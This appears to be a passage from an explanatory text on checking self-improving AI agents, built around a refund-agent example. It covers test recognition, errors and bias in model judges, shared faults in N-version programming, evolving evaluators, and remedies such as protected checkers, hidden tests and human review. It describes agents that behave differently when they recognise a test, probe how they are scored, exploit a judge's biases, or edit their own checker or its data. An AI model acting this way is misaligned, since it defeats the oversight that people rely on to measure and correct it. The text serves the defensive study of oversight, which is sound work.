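Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Agents have also tried to find out how their work was being scored.

Any bound that comes from tests alone is weaker if the system can recognise tests. Suppose a version of the refund agent recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the refund limit on those, but breaks it on 1% of the requests it takes to be real. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without a violation. After 300 clean tests, the bound for real requests is about 10%, ten times the 1% that the 3/n rule would give. If the agent recognised every test, clean results would give no bound for real requests.

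The share of tests the agent recognises is usually unknown, so the supervisor can't simply correct for this. It can make tests more like real requests, for instance by replaying recent requests. A monitor on live conversations doesn't have this problem, because it checks what the agent does with real customers. The payment program also blocks an oversized refund whether or not the agent has classified the request as a test.

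### Random errors and biases in a judge

A checker can also be wrong when the component has not affected it. Language models that grade other models make many such errors, such as the false zeros that Tayebati and colleagues found while developing their harness.

Random errors by the judge increase the number of tests needed. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of replies, good or bad. A version that really fails 5% of requests then appears to fail 14%, and one that fails 8% appears to fail 16.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4, and the results vary more from test to test. Compared with using a perfect judge, the supervisor needs about 3.3 times as many tests to tell the two versions apart equally reliably.

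Biases are worse because running more tests doesn't remove them. If a judge gives long replies higher scores, an agent that keeps its highest-scoring edits will gradually write longer replies, and its scores will rise steadily. In a July 2026 post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a Cambridge-led university group, report that language-model reviewers in their setup accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. A system that learns to write papers from such a reviewer could get more of them accepted without writing better ones.

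### Faults that the checker and the component share

A checker is most useful when it gets right the cases that the component gets wrong. Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of requests wrong and a second model checks its replies. If the checker misses a random 10% of the errors, 0.5% of all replies are wrong and still pass. But if the checker makes the same mistake as the agent on half of the errors and misses 10% of the rest, 2.75% of all replies are wrong and still pass.

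The best-known evidence about shared faults comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At the time, engineers were proposing *N-version programming* for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority result.

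Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its 241 results per test with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests.

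Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and none of the shared faults the researchers had examined was confined to one university. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

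Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small problem and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

Coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

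Changing the programming language gave only limited protection against shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. This fits the conclusion of Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures.

Ron and colleagues still argue for combining programs, because a majority vote among three lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, so voting removed errors unique to one program but not errors that several programs shared.

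### The test as a ceiling

Iacob and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. The system keeps whatever scores higher, so once the candidates all score about the same, it can't choose between them. Iacob and colleagues found that their own searches stalled when they kept the evaluation fixed.

"Ceiling" is a little too strong, since an agent can acquire abilities that nobody tests. But the system can't select for those abilities, so they may disappear again. The chain of changes that Moser and colleagues construct is more worrying, because the agent gets worse while its score still has room to rise.

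Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluator as well as the agents. It keeps its evaluators fixed for a stretch of the search. At a checkpoint, it compares the current evaluator with possible replacements on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, called the anchor. It adopts a replacement only if a cautious estimate of the replacement's accuracy is higher than the current evaluator's. It then erases the old evaluator's scores so that it doesn't rank agents by a mixture of standards. Rescoring takes a lot of computation, so the gaps between checkpoints keep doubling.

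The published results are early and mixed. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of papers by a writer from the fixed-evaluator system and 40.5% of papers by the best writer from the new system. The best writer came from a search about five times as long as the baseline's, but a writer from a search about as long as the baseline's reached 38.8%. These figures don't establish that the new system's papers were better, because one of the four reviewers came from that system and the researchers had found that automated reviewers can favour AI-written papers. On mathematical proofs, a hand-built system earned full marks 55.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the best evolved system.

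The researchers also collected AI-written papers that the old reviewer had wrongly accepted and rewarded a new reviewer for catching them. The anchor kept the new reviewer from simply rejecting everything. The new reviewer held AI and human papers to a similar standard and was about as accurate on the anchor as the old one.

In the coding experiments, nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the coder and its reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues present this as efficient, because one good edit can improve both. For a supervisor it is also a risk, because a bad edit to shared code can give the component and the next reviewer the same fault. The anchor will expose that fault only if it contains a case where the fault matters.

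### Weighing the remedies

The most basic protection is to keep the checker where the component can't edit it. This takes little effort, and no other protection works reliably without it, because a component that can rewrite its checker can give itself any score. The marker case shows that the logs, timers and test data the checker uses need the same protection. Even with these protections, a component can still exploit a flaw in the checker.

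When requirements are exact, the strongest remedy is a checker small enough to prove correct, such as the payment program. It has little code in which a fault could go unnoticed, and it makes no subjective judgments that an agent could learn to exploit.

For requirements that no short program can check, such as helpful advice, the shop can combine varied checkers. The experiments with multiple versions suggest varying the method of checking, because versions by different authors or in different programming languages still shared many faults. A price lookup, a language model and a member of staff are less likely to make the same mistake than three language models. The shop can treat disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310's slat and flap control ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much, because the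 crew could still fly and land safely without it. A shop that passed a reply only when every checker approved it would accept fewer bad replies, but it would send more good ones to staff and still let through any error that all the checkers missed.

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to tailor its changes to pass the gate. Moser and colleagues point out that this protection weakens over time, because the agent can learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones or from leaked transcripts. Returning only the decision, as REUSE does, slows this learning. Drawing new test cases at random after the agent has submitted its change works better, because the agent can't fit its change to cases that haven't been chosen yet, though it can still learn what kinds of cases tend to come up.

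Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, and it is how the researchers found the deleted markers. It is also slow, so staff could read 150 changes but not the thousand a day that a busy refund agent might propose. They can start with the changes that raised the score most or most suddenly, since a change that exploits the checker is likely to be among them. People also have biases, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Reviewers should therefore look at what the change does and the evidence for it, as well as how good the agent's replies seem.

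### Where the regress stops

Every checker can be wrong, so each may need a checker of its own. In practice the chain can be short, as long as each checker does a simpler job than whatever it checks. The refund agent holds conversations in ordinary language. The payment program only compares numbers and looks up approvals. A proof checker that verifies the payment program only confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. After a few steps, the remaining program is small enough for several people to read in full.

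The chain then ends in assumptions the shop accepts for other reasons. It trusts that the processor works because millions of others like it do, and that the staff system's approvals are genuine because the shop controls who can log in. It also has to trust that "no refund above 100 dollars without approval" is the rule it wants, which no program can decide. An attack or a mistake can make any of these assumptions false, so the shop should write them down and check them occasionally. But they don't change when the agent edits its rule file, so the shop doesn't have to recheck them after every edit.

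No simpler program can check a checker that judges advice, so the shop has to measure the checker's error rate. Staff can regrade a random sample of the replies it passed. If they find no bad replies among 300, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of passed replies that those staff would consider bad. The sample has to come from the system's current version, since a new version may have learned what the checker tends to miss. If staff often disagree about the same reply, the shop has to define good advice before any checker can judge it correctly.
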